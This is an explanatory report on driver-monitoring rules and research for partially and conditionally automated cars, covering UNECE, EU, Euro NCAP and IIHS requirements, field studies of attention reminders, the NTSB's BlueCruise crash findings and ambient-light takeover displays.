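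The five-second limit is looser than the EU's limit for manual driving, which requires a warning within 3.5 seconds when a driver looks into their lap above 50 km/h. The European Commission lets carmakers deactivate that warning automatically while a Level 2 system with suitable driver monitoring is on, and the five-second limit then applies. The Level 2 rule is stricter about where the driver looks, because even the dashboard counts as looking away, and it also requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances. Still, it is odd that a driver may look down for longer before a warning when the automation is on, since watching the road is most of a Level 2 driver's job.

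The original 2024 regulation also requires a reminder when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the driver's eyes are on the road. UN delegates have been extending the rules to hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a draft, sent for a vote in June 2026, that covers manoeuvres the car starts by itself, both on ordinary roads and when it isn't giving hands-on reminders. The draft also strengthens driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists another proposal that would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads.

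At the January meeting on the draft, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety failings. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that Level 2 was coming too close to automated driving. Norway's concern is reasonable, because each extension gives drivers less to do while leaving them fully responsible for the driving.

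At Level 3 the driver may look away, so UNECE requires the car to detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. These can be blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the car cannot detect two, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver still does not react, the car must follow with a takeover request within 15 seconds. It must also request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

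Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered both signs. Up to 30 seconds may pass before the warning and another 15 before the takeover request. The request must grow stronger within four seconds and include vibration. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. This usually means slowing to a stop in the safest place it can reach. The manoeuvre may therefore begin 55 seconds after the driver falls asleep, by which time a car travelling at 130 km/h has covered about two kilometres. This delay is acceptable only because a Level 3 system keeps driving competently in the meantime.

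The availability check detects a driver who is asleep, ill or absent, but it does not measure how quickly the driver could take over. A driver engrossed in a film counts as available because they still blink and shift in their seat.

The rules on handing back control require more checks of the driver's attention. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request, the automation may switch off in response only if the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or mirrors. A driver can still override the system by steering hard enough, but the force required depends partly on whether they seem attentive. This helps prevent a startled driver from overriding the system by grabbing the wheel on reflex.

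### How accurate the detectors have to be

The European Commission requires carmakers to test drowsiness warnings on people because no machine can imitate a sleepy person well enough. At least ten participants drive in a simulator, or on a road with a safety backup such as a second driver. They rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the warnings because they might wake the participants up before their next rating.

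The main measure is *sensitivity*, the share of drowsy episodes that the system catches:

sensitivity = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + missed episodes)

A system passes if it detects more than 40 per cent of drowsy episodes, averaged across participants, or 35 per cent on an open road. A system that misses more than half of all drowsy episodes can therefore be legal. Carmakers can instead show statistically that the system detects more than 20 per cent of episodes for 95 per cent of participants. The Commission explained in 2021 that it had set realistic targets because drowsiness affects people differently and the technology was relatively immature. The best systems may now do much better, but the rules do not require carmakers to publish their results, so a buyer knows only that a car's system passed.

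The scoring rules also tend to raise the measured sensitivity. A warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher, but the absence of a warning counts as a miss only if the rating reaches at least 8. If the rating rises to 8 without a warning and then falls back to 7, the carmaker records an outlier instead of a miss. If it falls below 7, the carmaker discards the data as unreliable. This caution is partly justified because people judge their own sleepiness imperfectly.

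The minimum of ten people is also very small, so luck can affect the result. A system that catches 30 per cent of drowsy episodes on average, tested on ten people with one episode each, would have about a 35 per cent chance of catching the four or more needed to pass on an open road. In a simulator, where it would need at least five, its chance of passing would be about 15 per cent. A carmaker can reduce the effect of luck by testing more people, but the rules do not require it.

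The distraction test is simpler because a test driver can look away on command. Under the European Commission's procedure, the driver looks at up to 14 kinds of location, including each knee, the glove box, the air vents and the central screen, once at low speed and once at 50 to 65 km/h. At the higher speed, the warning must come within 4 seconds, which includes half a second of leeway. If the warning does not come in time, the testers repeat that glance up to twice. Missing both repeats for any one glance fails the whole test.

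This test is much stricter than the drowsiness trial, but it covers an easier problem because the driver holds a clear, steady gaze at a known place. In traffic, people fidget, squint and glance about.

Neither pass mark limits false alarms. The rules require carmakers in general terms to minimise errors, and approval authorities can ask about them, but a drowsiness system that warned every driver every few minutes would get a perfect score for sensitivity. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, includes false-alarm data in the evidence that carmakers submit under its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025). For lorries, its *Trucks SD Occupant Monitoring Test Protocol* is meant to reward drowsiness systems that beat the EU's minimum sensitivity and rarely give false alarms.

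### Drivers and states that detectors miss

A drowsiness detector can pass a test of average performance even if it fails for some people. If it catches 60 per cent of episodes in eight participants and none in the other two, its average is 48 per cent, which is enough to pass. The European Commission prefers the alternative test, which sets a minimum for 95 per cent of participants, because it better ensures that the system works for everyone, but carmakers may choose the average.

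Cameras can monitor some drivers less accurately than others because glasses reflect light, caps shade the eyes, and people's eyes differ in how far they open. If software treated any eye open less than 5 millimetres as drooping, a driver whose eyes normally open 6 millimetres would seem drowsy after a tiny change, while one whose eyes normally open 12 millimetres could be half asleep before the software detected it. Software that first learns each driver's normal eye opening can reduce this problem.

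The EU's distraction test does little to show whether a system works better for some drivers than for others. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Carmakers must separately document that their system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, but a system can pass the authority's spot check after being tested on only one clean-shaven person.

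Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) is more demanding. To earn points for monitoring, a system must work for men and women aged from 16–18 to 80, for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale and for eyes that open between 6 and 12 millimetres. It must also work for drivers with beards, face masks or clear glasses. It may stop working if the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a low hat, but it must then inform the driver within ten seconds. Carmakers supply most of the evidence, and laboratories check only a sample. The protocol does not report error rates for each group, so it cannot show how much performance still differs between groups.

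UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot at present directly assess "cognitive disengagement", or a wandering mind. The EU allows carmakers to use additional signals to detect cognitive distraction but does not require them to. A daydreaming driver who looks at the road therefore passes every gaze test described here. This is a serious weakness at Level 2, where long periods of supervision encourage daydreaming.

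### Why most drowsiness warnings can be wrong

Suppose that drivers are drowsy 2 per cent of the time, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of drowsy periods and wrongly flags 5 per cent of alert ones. These rates are illustrative. Over 10,000 periods of five minutes, the results are:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver drowsy | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Driver alert | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
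| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 warnings, about a quarter, are correct, because there are 49 times as many alert periods as drowsy ones. Over 833 hours of driving, the system would give a false warning every 1.7 hours and a correct one every 5.2 hours on average. A person who never drives drowsy would get only false warnings.

Catching more drowsy periods barely raises the share of warnings that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 200, only 29 per cent of its warnings would be correct. For half to be correct at the original sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.6 per cent of alert periods. If its sensitivity were at the EU's 40 per cent minimum and it still wrongly flagged 5 per cent of alert periods, one warning in seven would be correct.

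The share of correct warnings also depends on when people drive. If drivers on a night motorway were drowsy 20 per cent of the time, the original detector would be right in four warnings out of five. A carmaker could reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive on a short morning trip and more sensitive late at night or after several hours of driving. It would then miss more episodes among people who are unexpectedly sleepy in the morning, such as nurses driving home from a night shift.

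False alarms damage trust because drivers learn from experience how often the warnings are right. If three in four are wrong, it is reasonable to start ignoring them, and a driver who does will probably ignore the correct one too. Drivers can also silence warnings they find irritating, and the system then cannot alert them, however accurate its detection is.

Human-factors researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting on a warning, from *reliance*, assuming that all is well when there is none. In the example, the absence of a warning seems trustworthy because drivers are alert in 99.6 per cent of such periods, but they are alert in 98 per cent of all periods anyway. A drowsy driver can rely on it much less, because this detector misses one drowsy period in five and a detector at the EU minimum misses three in five. Drivers may end up with too little trust in the warnings while still relying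 too heavily on their absence.

### How Euro NCAP rewards a less intrusive response

A car can respond to an uncertain reading of the driver's state without giving a warning. For example, it can prepare to brake earlier, which an alert driver may never notice. Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme rewards this kind of adaptive design. Its ratings are voluntary, but carmakers want high ratings. Drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two points, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, and driver monitoring is now worth 25 points, with 7.5 for warnings and 17.5 for changes in how the car behaves.

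Most of the points for changes involve the collision warning or automatic emergency braking. Euro NCAP requires one or both of them to act at least 200 milliseconds earlier when the driver is distracted or impaired. At 80 km/h, the car travels 4.4 metres in that time. The change must take effect within a second of the driver starting to look away, well before a distraction warning is due. Carmakers can also make lane-keeping assistance firmer for distracted drivers, and reduce it or suppress its warnings for attentive ones.

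The scheme also distinguishes between reasons for looking away. Because checking a mirror is part of driving, a carmaker earns points for adjusting the car's sensitivity during a long look at one, but none for warning the driver. It earns points for both responses when the driver takes a long look at the footwell. For repeated short glances, which the EU's minimum rules can miss, the scheme suggests a limit of 10 seconds of looking away within any 30-second period. A driver who alternates three seconds looking at a phone with one second looking at the road would reach that limit after 13 seconds, provided the system did not treat each brief look up as a full return of attention.

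The scheme's drowsiness threshold is close to the EU's. It gives separate points for detecting microsleeps, in which the eyes close for one to two seconds, and sleep, in which they stay closed for at least three. If a driver's eyes stay closed for six seconds, or the driver ignores a distraction warning for three seconds, the car may treat the driver as unresponsive. To earn those points, the car must be able to keep its lane, avoid vehicles ahead, and stop or slow to less than 10 km/h.

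This approach reduces the harm from a false alarm but does not remove it. Braking too early can startle the driver or the driver behind, although a shift of 200 milliseconds is small. Adjusting the brakes also does not wake a sleepy driver, who still needs a warning and then a rest.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes a drive on public roads to check for annoying alerts. Testers note each irrelevant alert, such as a distraction warning while they are looking at the road or a drowsiness warning while they feel wide awake. Euro NCAP may withhold points if drivers are likely to find a feature seriously objectionable, but the procedure sets no numerical limit on false alarms.

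The sleep tests check whether the car responds to closed eyes. Alert people close their eyes on a test track, often while wearing a randomly chosen hat, mask or pair of sunglasses. For drowsiness before the eyes close, when a warning would be most useful, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmaker's own evidence but reserves the right to investigate.

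## Attention reminders in cars on the road

Attention reminders tell a driver who seems inattentive to look at the road or touch the wheel. Most cars with Level 2 automation have them, and they are an adaptive design because they respond to what the driver does. They also provide the best evidence of what drivers learn from weeks of daily reminders, which approval tests can't show, although those tests can show whether a car detects an inattentive driver.

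All the cars in this section are Level 2, but the evidence is also relevant to Level 3, where a takeover request grows stronger if the driver doesn't respond, until the car slows down. Level 3 owners will experience that sequence repeatedly and may learn how long they can wait before responding. A driver who knows that the car waits ten seconds before slowing may finish reading a paragraph first, which uses up the takeover buffer. The figures on distraction don't apply to Level 3, because a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away.

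### How a reminder escalates

Reminders usually start mildly, to avoid annoying or startling the driver, and add signals if the driver does not respond. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence for Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 with a sensor in the steering wheel. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes the camera-based sequence for BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E.

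| Stage | Autopilot (wheel sensor) | BlueCruise, hands-free (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little turning force on the wheel; the timing varies with the road and the driver's behaviour | Eyes off the road for 5 seconds without a break |
| First reminder | Grey icon, written instruction and flashing blue light, without sound, for up to about 15 seconds | Message on the dashboard, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the dashboard |
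| Stronger reminder | Red icon, faster flashing and one tone, then two | Chime after 3 more seconds if there was none before; then continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel |
| Last resort | Continuous tone and slowdown; no Autopilot for the rest of the drive | Braking to 10 km/h or to a complete stop |

Autopilot sometimes skips steps. In three cases that Mueller and colleagues recorded, it went straight from the silent reminder to the last stage. The slowdown reduces the severity of any collision and is harder to ignore than a sound. As a penalty, the lockout stops the driver from switching the system on again. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more.

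Some steering wheel sensors measure turning force, or torque. A hand resting lightly on the rim produces hardly any, so drivers can get a reminder even when they are holding the wheel and watching the road. They can also avoid one by nudging the wheel while reading a message. Some carmakers use touch sensors instead, which detect a light hold but not whether the driver is watching the road.

A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but its software needs a rule for how long the driver must look back at the road. In BlueCruise, a glance of 0.2 seconds was normally enough to restart the five-second timer.

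The BlueCruise camera was also designed to detect only distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness warning works only while the driver is steering by hand. A driver who became drowsy while using BlueCruise but kept their eyes on the road would have had no warning from either system.

### A month with Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people respond to these reminders over time. Fourteen people who had never used Level 2 automation each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month, after about an hour and a half of training. Twelve were men, and all were between 25 and 58 years old. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road.

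The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,571 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every 5 km. They ended 98 per cent of these during the silent stage. Seventy-two reminders escalated further, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
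| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The rate of silent reminders rose by 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 38) and the rate of escalated reminders fell by 64 per cent (23 to 83). The second estimate is much less certain because it is based on only 72 events.

Drivers ended silent reminders about 0.4 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first, which Mueller and colleagues interpret as learning to respond faster. But in both weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on it. Drivers could also end reminders with controls on the wheel, so they may just have become better at dismissing them. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

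Mueller and colleagues also examined the drivers' behaviour from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after it. Around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing non-driving tasks each rose by 9 points.

The silent reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77 per cent of the time before the reminder and 56 per cent during it. The Model 3 has no display behind the wheel, so drivers turned to the central screen, where the reminder appeared. About half of the silent reminders went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel, so Autopilot often distracted people who were following its instructions.

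One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall from nine to one is weak evidence about drivers in general. The driver's hands were visible in nine of the lockout sequences, and in eight of those at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder began. Some of these drivers may not have understood that they had to turn the wheel slightly as well as hold it. Three of the four drivers locked out of Autopilot tried to switch it back on during the same trip, which suggests that they had missed or misunderstood the message.

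The study had no comparison group that received different reminders or none, so it cannot separate the reminders' effect from that of drivers' growing familiarity with the car. The software also changed several times during the study. The researchers could not code where drivers were looking for about a third of the silent reminders and more than half of the escalated ones, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

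### Distraction with Volvo's Pilot Assist

A second study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, covered 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The first group of 10 drove before either update, the second group of 10 drove after a change to lane centring, and the third group of 9 drove after a further change to the attention reminders.

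All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The first two groups were more distracted in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group's behaviour stayed about the same, but its members were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system.

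That third group had the updated reminders. The data don't show that the update stopped distraction from growing, or that it failed to reduce it, because the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they could not be sure that the software explained the differences. The finding common to all three groups is more reliable, especially as it fits an earlier Volvo study. Drivers in that study became more than twice as likely to appear disengaged over a month with Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

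### Reminders work, and they teach the minimum

Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS Tesla study, called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but said better safeguards were needed to make the change translate into attention. David Harkey, the institute's president, drew a different lesson from the studies, saying that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

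The Tesla data support both of them. Drivers learned to respond before the tones and the slowdown, so fewer reminders escalated. They also learned that the early stage had almost no consequences for them, so they let it begin more often. One would expect both changes from drivers who had worked out the timing of the sequence. The reminders became more accurate because the drivers were behaving worse. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers with a hand on the wheel, while by the fourth, most went to drivers with both hands off it.

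Although escalations fell, the total time drivers spent under an alert did not. Multiplying the estimated rates by the estimated durations gives about 970 seconds of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 1,040 in the fourth. The calculation is rough, and a driver can be inattentive without triggering an alert or attentive during one. Mueller and colleagues did not examine attention over whole trips, so they can't say whether drivers became more or less attentive overall.

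Drivers learn from reminders to give whatever response the sensor accepts, such as a nudge of the steering wheel. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier and escalating them faster, which would leave drivers less time to do something else. They also propose, more speculatively, that the car's response should depend on how often a driver has triggered reminders on the same trip. A driver who kept looking away would then get a stronger response than one who had looked away once.

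It is unclear how many more crashes the extra distraction causes, but Level 2 automation does not seem to provide a safety benefit that would make up for it. In IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with Nissan's Level 2 system had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance features, while those with only collision warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54 per cent fewer. But the apparent benefit of the Level 2 system was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. Better headlights on the cars that had it may explain part of the difference. The crash records also did not show whether the automation was on.

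### Steering that drivers can share

A preventive alternative is to let the driver steer without switching the automation off. In a car with *shared steering*, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, a driver can move away from a lorry in the next lane while lane centring stays on. The idea is that drivers who can easily join in the steering will stay more involved.

Some Level 2 systems discourage drivers from steering while the system is on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) explains that Autopilot switches off when the driver steers and stays off until the driver reactivates it. General Motors' Super Cruise also stops steering, but resumes after the driver has returned the car to the centre of the lane and let go of the wheel. BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep working while the driver steers.

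Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of these four systems. The users watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of the same make as theirs, and said what they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in another, the trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane.

Owners of cars with shared steering were 40 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free beside the steady trailer, and 48 per cent less likely beside the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 26 per cent beside the steady trailer and 29 per cent beside the weaving one. The two groups gave similar answers about staying hands-free on an empty road.

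Most owners in both groups believed that their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so it is less likely that they were just repeating what they knew about their system. As Mueller suggests, experience may have shaped their habits without their noticing, because steering is a nuisance if it switches the system off every time.

The survey measured what people said they would do, and owners had chosen their own cars. Each group included only two makes, so differences between the brands or their customers could explain some of the result. But each group had one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that difference alone can't explain the result.

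NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which steering systems that yielded more easily to the driver kept the car less precisely centred in its lane but improved engagement. Drivers could feel that the steering was imperfect and relied on it less. NTSB considers this benefit limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. The IIHS results combine BlueCruise with ProPILOT Assist, so they don't establish whether shared steering helps in a hands-free car. Shared steering is meant to keep people involved in driving, so at Level 3 it is of little use to a driver who is reading.

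### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began rating Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) assigns each system penalty points in seven categories. A total of 9 or less is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor.

| Category | Requirement for a good rating | Penalty for a poor one |
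|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | The car detects where the driver's eyes and head are directed and whether their hands are ready to steer | 30 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of signal within 10 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 30 |
| Emergency procedures | A slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help and a lockout for the rest of the drive | 30 |
| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms every automatic lane change | 5 |
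| Restarting after a stop | The car does not move off by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away | 5 |
| Shared steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane | 10 |
| Safety features | The automation requires a fastened seat belt, automatic emergency braking and lane-departure protection | 50 |

The scheme gives much more weight to detecting and correcting inattention than to preventing it. A system can lose 90 points in the first three categories, but at most 10 for lacking shared steering. That seems reasonable for now, given how little evidence there is on shared steering.

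IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports ratings for the first 14 systems. Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems marginal, and the other 11 poor. When a test driver looked down and held a phone-sized block in both hands, Teammate gave a visual and audible alert after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

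These appear to be the latest results. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* lists the same 14 systems, and IIHS's headlines from May to October 2026 include no new safeguard ratings. The list adds a requirement that the automation should not work above 80 mph (129 km/h). Carmakers have updated their software since 2024, so the ratings may no longer describe the cars they sell.

BlueCruise was rated poor overall but good for its attention reminders. It received 73 penalty points, 50 of them for safety features, because drivers could use it with features such as automatic emergency braking switched off. However, the reminder test requires the driver to look down continuously until the test ends, so it does not measure what happens when a driver repeatedly glances up for a moment.

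### What happened in the two BlueCruise crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

NTSB recovered the record of where the Ford driver had been looking. In the last five seconds, while the car covered 167 metres, he alternated between the central screen and the road:

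| Central screen | Road |
|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.0 second | 0.2 seconds |

Each glance at the road restarted the timer, and the software classified the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. He received eyes-off-road alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

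Each reminder got the driver to look up, but not for long enough to recognise a stopped car. Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds of looking away in any 30 would have covered this pattern, especially since the NTSB notes that the timer for this limit restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. An alert under that rule might have come early enough to help, although he could have responded with another brief glance.

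Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 117 km/h, in roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and was probably using a phone. She had received an eyes-off-road alert 26 seconds before the crash, but in the last five seconds the camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen. NTSB's tests showed that the system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object in the same line of sight.

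The cars' other systems were unlikely to make up for the drivers' inattention. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because of concern about false alarms and sudden braking. Ford also told NTSB that it would not expect that generation of emergency braking to respond reliably in such conditions. Both cars allowed shared steering, but neither driver was using it. One was not touching the wheel, and the other seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

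NTSB blamed both crashes partly on the drivers' overreliance on the automation. It recommended that Ford make its monitoring respond to accumulated short glances, distinguish attention to the road from attention to objects between the driver and the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously and pointed out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. That finding is compatible with the recommendations, because the timer restarted as Ford had designed it to.

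### Tesla's recall and the US regulator

NTSB can only recommend rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets them, and it had no performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB published its findings in March 2026. NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same improvements in every new car with Level 2 automation. NTSB also asked for crash recorders to store driver alerts, which US rules do not require.

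Without such records, it is hard to find out how often reminders fail. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, with 2,439 reports. NTSB attributes much of that share to Tesla's automatic data transmission, which detects crashes that other carmakers may never hear about, so the totals can't show whose reminders work best.

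In December 2023, after the field study, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to strengthen the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. The 14 drivers in the study used software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot did not use the cabin camera to monitor them, and IIHS also rated a version from before the recall. Neither result shows whether the later safeguards keep drivers more attentive.

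Some drivers still seem to get past the attention reminders. In September 2026, Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or hides the driver's eyes. Tesla has said both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

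The videos can't show how common sleeping is, and some may be staged. If even a few are genuine, those cars kept driving unsupervised for at least the length of the recording. NHTSA has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving, but they mainly concern how the software drives. One, covering 2.9 million cars, follows more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The other, covering 3.2 million, concerns whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver about it.

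## Ambient light that shows how reliable the automation is

Attention reminders respond to what the driver does. Some researchers have instead built preventive displays, which show every driver how reliable the automation is at that moment. A driver reading during Level 3 automation could then see that a takeover request was becoming more likely and prepare.

In *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers' Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*, Figalová, Chuang and colleagues (2022) tested an ambient light display in a driving simulator at Ulm University. A strip of LEDs around the windscreen changed from green to yellow, orange and red as the automation became less reliable. The evidence is weak both that the light improved takeover performance and that it did not increase mental workload.

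### Why light at the edge of vision might work

A driver watching a film has to look away from it to read a message on the dashboard. The case for using ambient light instead is based on *multiple resource theory*, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed to explain why some pairs of tasks interfere with each other more than others.

In this theory, people have a limited capacity for processing information, but tasks that draw on different channels compete less. Vision has two such channels. Focal vision recognises objects and fine detail, and a film keeps it busy. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and registers orientation and movement. A coloured glow around the windscreen should therefore reach drivers without disturbing the film. (Seat vibration and even scents can also reach a driver whose eyes are busy.)

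Sharp central vision covers only about 5 degrees of a roughly 180-degree visual field, and people struggle to make out text or icons outside it, according to *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance* (Shi, Chai and colleagues, 2024). An ambient cue therefore has to rely on simple properties such as colour, brightness, movement and position.

Their own experiment gives the theory some support. Thirty students played Tetris on a phone in a simulated Level 3 car until two beeps and a visual signal prompted them to take over. The visual signal appeared on the instrument panel, on a head-up display (which projects information onto the windscreen) or on LED strips below and on both sides of the view of the road. Each student tried all three. The gaze figures cover the seven seconds after the request.

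| Visual signal | Takeover time | Looking at the road | Looking at the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | 2.69 s | 64.1% | 4.8% |
| Head-up display | 2.67 s | 64.3% | 7.6% |
| LED strips | 2.45 s | 68.4% | 0.4% |

The students hardly looked at the strips, so they must have read them with peripheral vision or relied on the beeps. The strips saved time only for the half of the students whose signals also showed which side was safe, with green for a clear lane and red for a blocked one. Those students probably saved time by reading the strips with peripheral vision, because the beeps were the same for every display. The average saving was about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels about 6 metres.

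Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues (2023), in *Is Users’ Trust during Automated Driving Different When Using an Ambient Light*, cite similar evidence from aviation. In a cockpit study, peripheral displays helped pilots notice more changes in the automation, and notice them sooner, without interfering with their other visual tasks any more than ordinary displays did. Kunze, in a doctoral thesis, first placed a display of the automation's uncertainty in the instrument cluster. It improved drivers' situation awareness but required more effort from them because they kept glancing at it. Kunze then turned to peripheral displays.

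The theory explains how drivers can notice a light with little disruption to another task, but they still have to decide how to respond. A driver who sees orange while reading must remember what the color means and judge whether to stop reading. If the driver looks up, the light has interrupted the reading.

### Four colours, ten requests and 14 false alarms

Figalová and colleagues analysed data from 42 drivers. Two-thirds were women, most were students, and their average age was about 23. Half had the reliability light. The other half, the control group, had a light strip that was green while the automation drove and red while they drove themselves, so it gave no advance warning.

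The car drove at 100 km/h on a rural road in light rain and fog while the drivers searched a screen in the centre console for a Q among 39 Os. Over four rides of about ten minutes, the car caught up with 20 slower cars. Ten sped away. The other ten braked, and an audible takeover request followed. The driver then had to switch off the automation, overtake, switch it back on and return to the search.

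Before each of the ten requests, the reliability light turned yellow for three seconds, orange for three seconds and red for one second. The researchers also programmed 14 false alarms, in which the light left green and returned to it without a request. Eight of these stopped at yellow, four at orange and two at red. Yellow therefore appeared 24 times in total.

| Colour | Times it appeared | Times a request followed | Share | Notice when the colour appeared |
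|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 24 | 10 | 42% | 7 seconds |
| Orange | 16 | 10 | 63% | 4 seconds |
| Red | 12 | 10 | 83% | 1 second |

In interviews afterwards, most of the drivers with the reliability light said they had learned to ignore yellow and act only on orange and red. This was sensible, because yellow came on 24 times for only ten requests. A driver who looked up every time would have done so needlessly 14 times. Waiting for orange cut the needless looks to six and still left four seconds to prepare. It was also safe, because orange came on before every request. Waiting for red would have avoided four more needless looks but left only a second.

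Engineers call this kind of display a *likelihood alarm*, because its stages show how probable a problem is. Figalová and colleagues chose four stages partly because of an experiment by Zirk and colleagues (2020), who compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two on-off alarms. The conservative on-off alarm gave few false alarms but missed some problems, while the liberal one went off at slight signs of trouble. People performed best with the conservative alarm. They did better with the four-stage alarm than with the three-stage or liberal ones, apparently because they merged its four stages into two and treated it like the conservative alarm. Zirk and colleagues recommend four stages where missing a problem would be dangerous.

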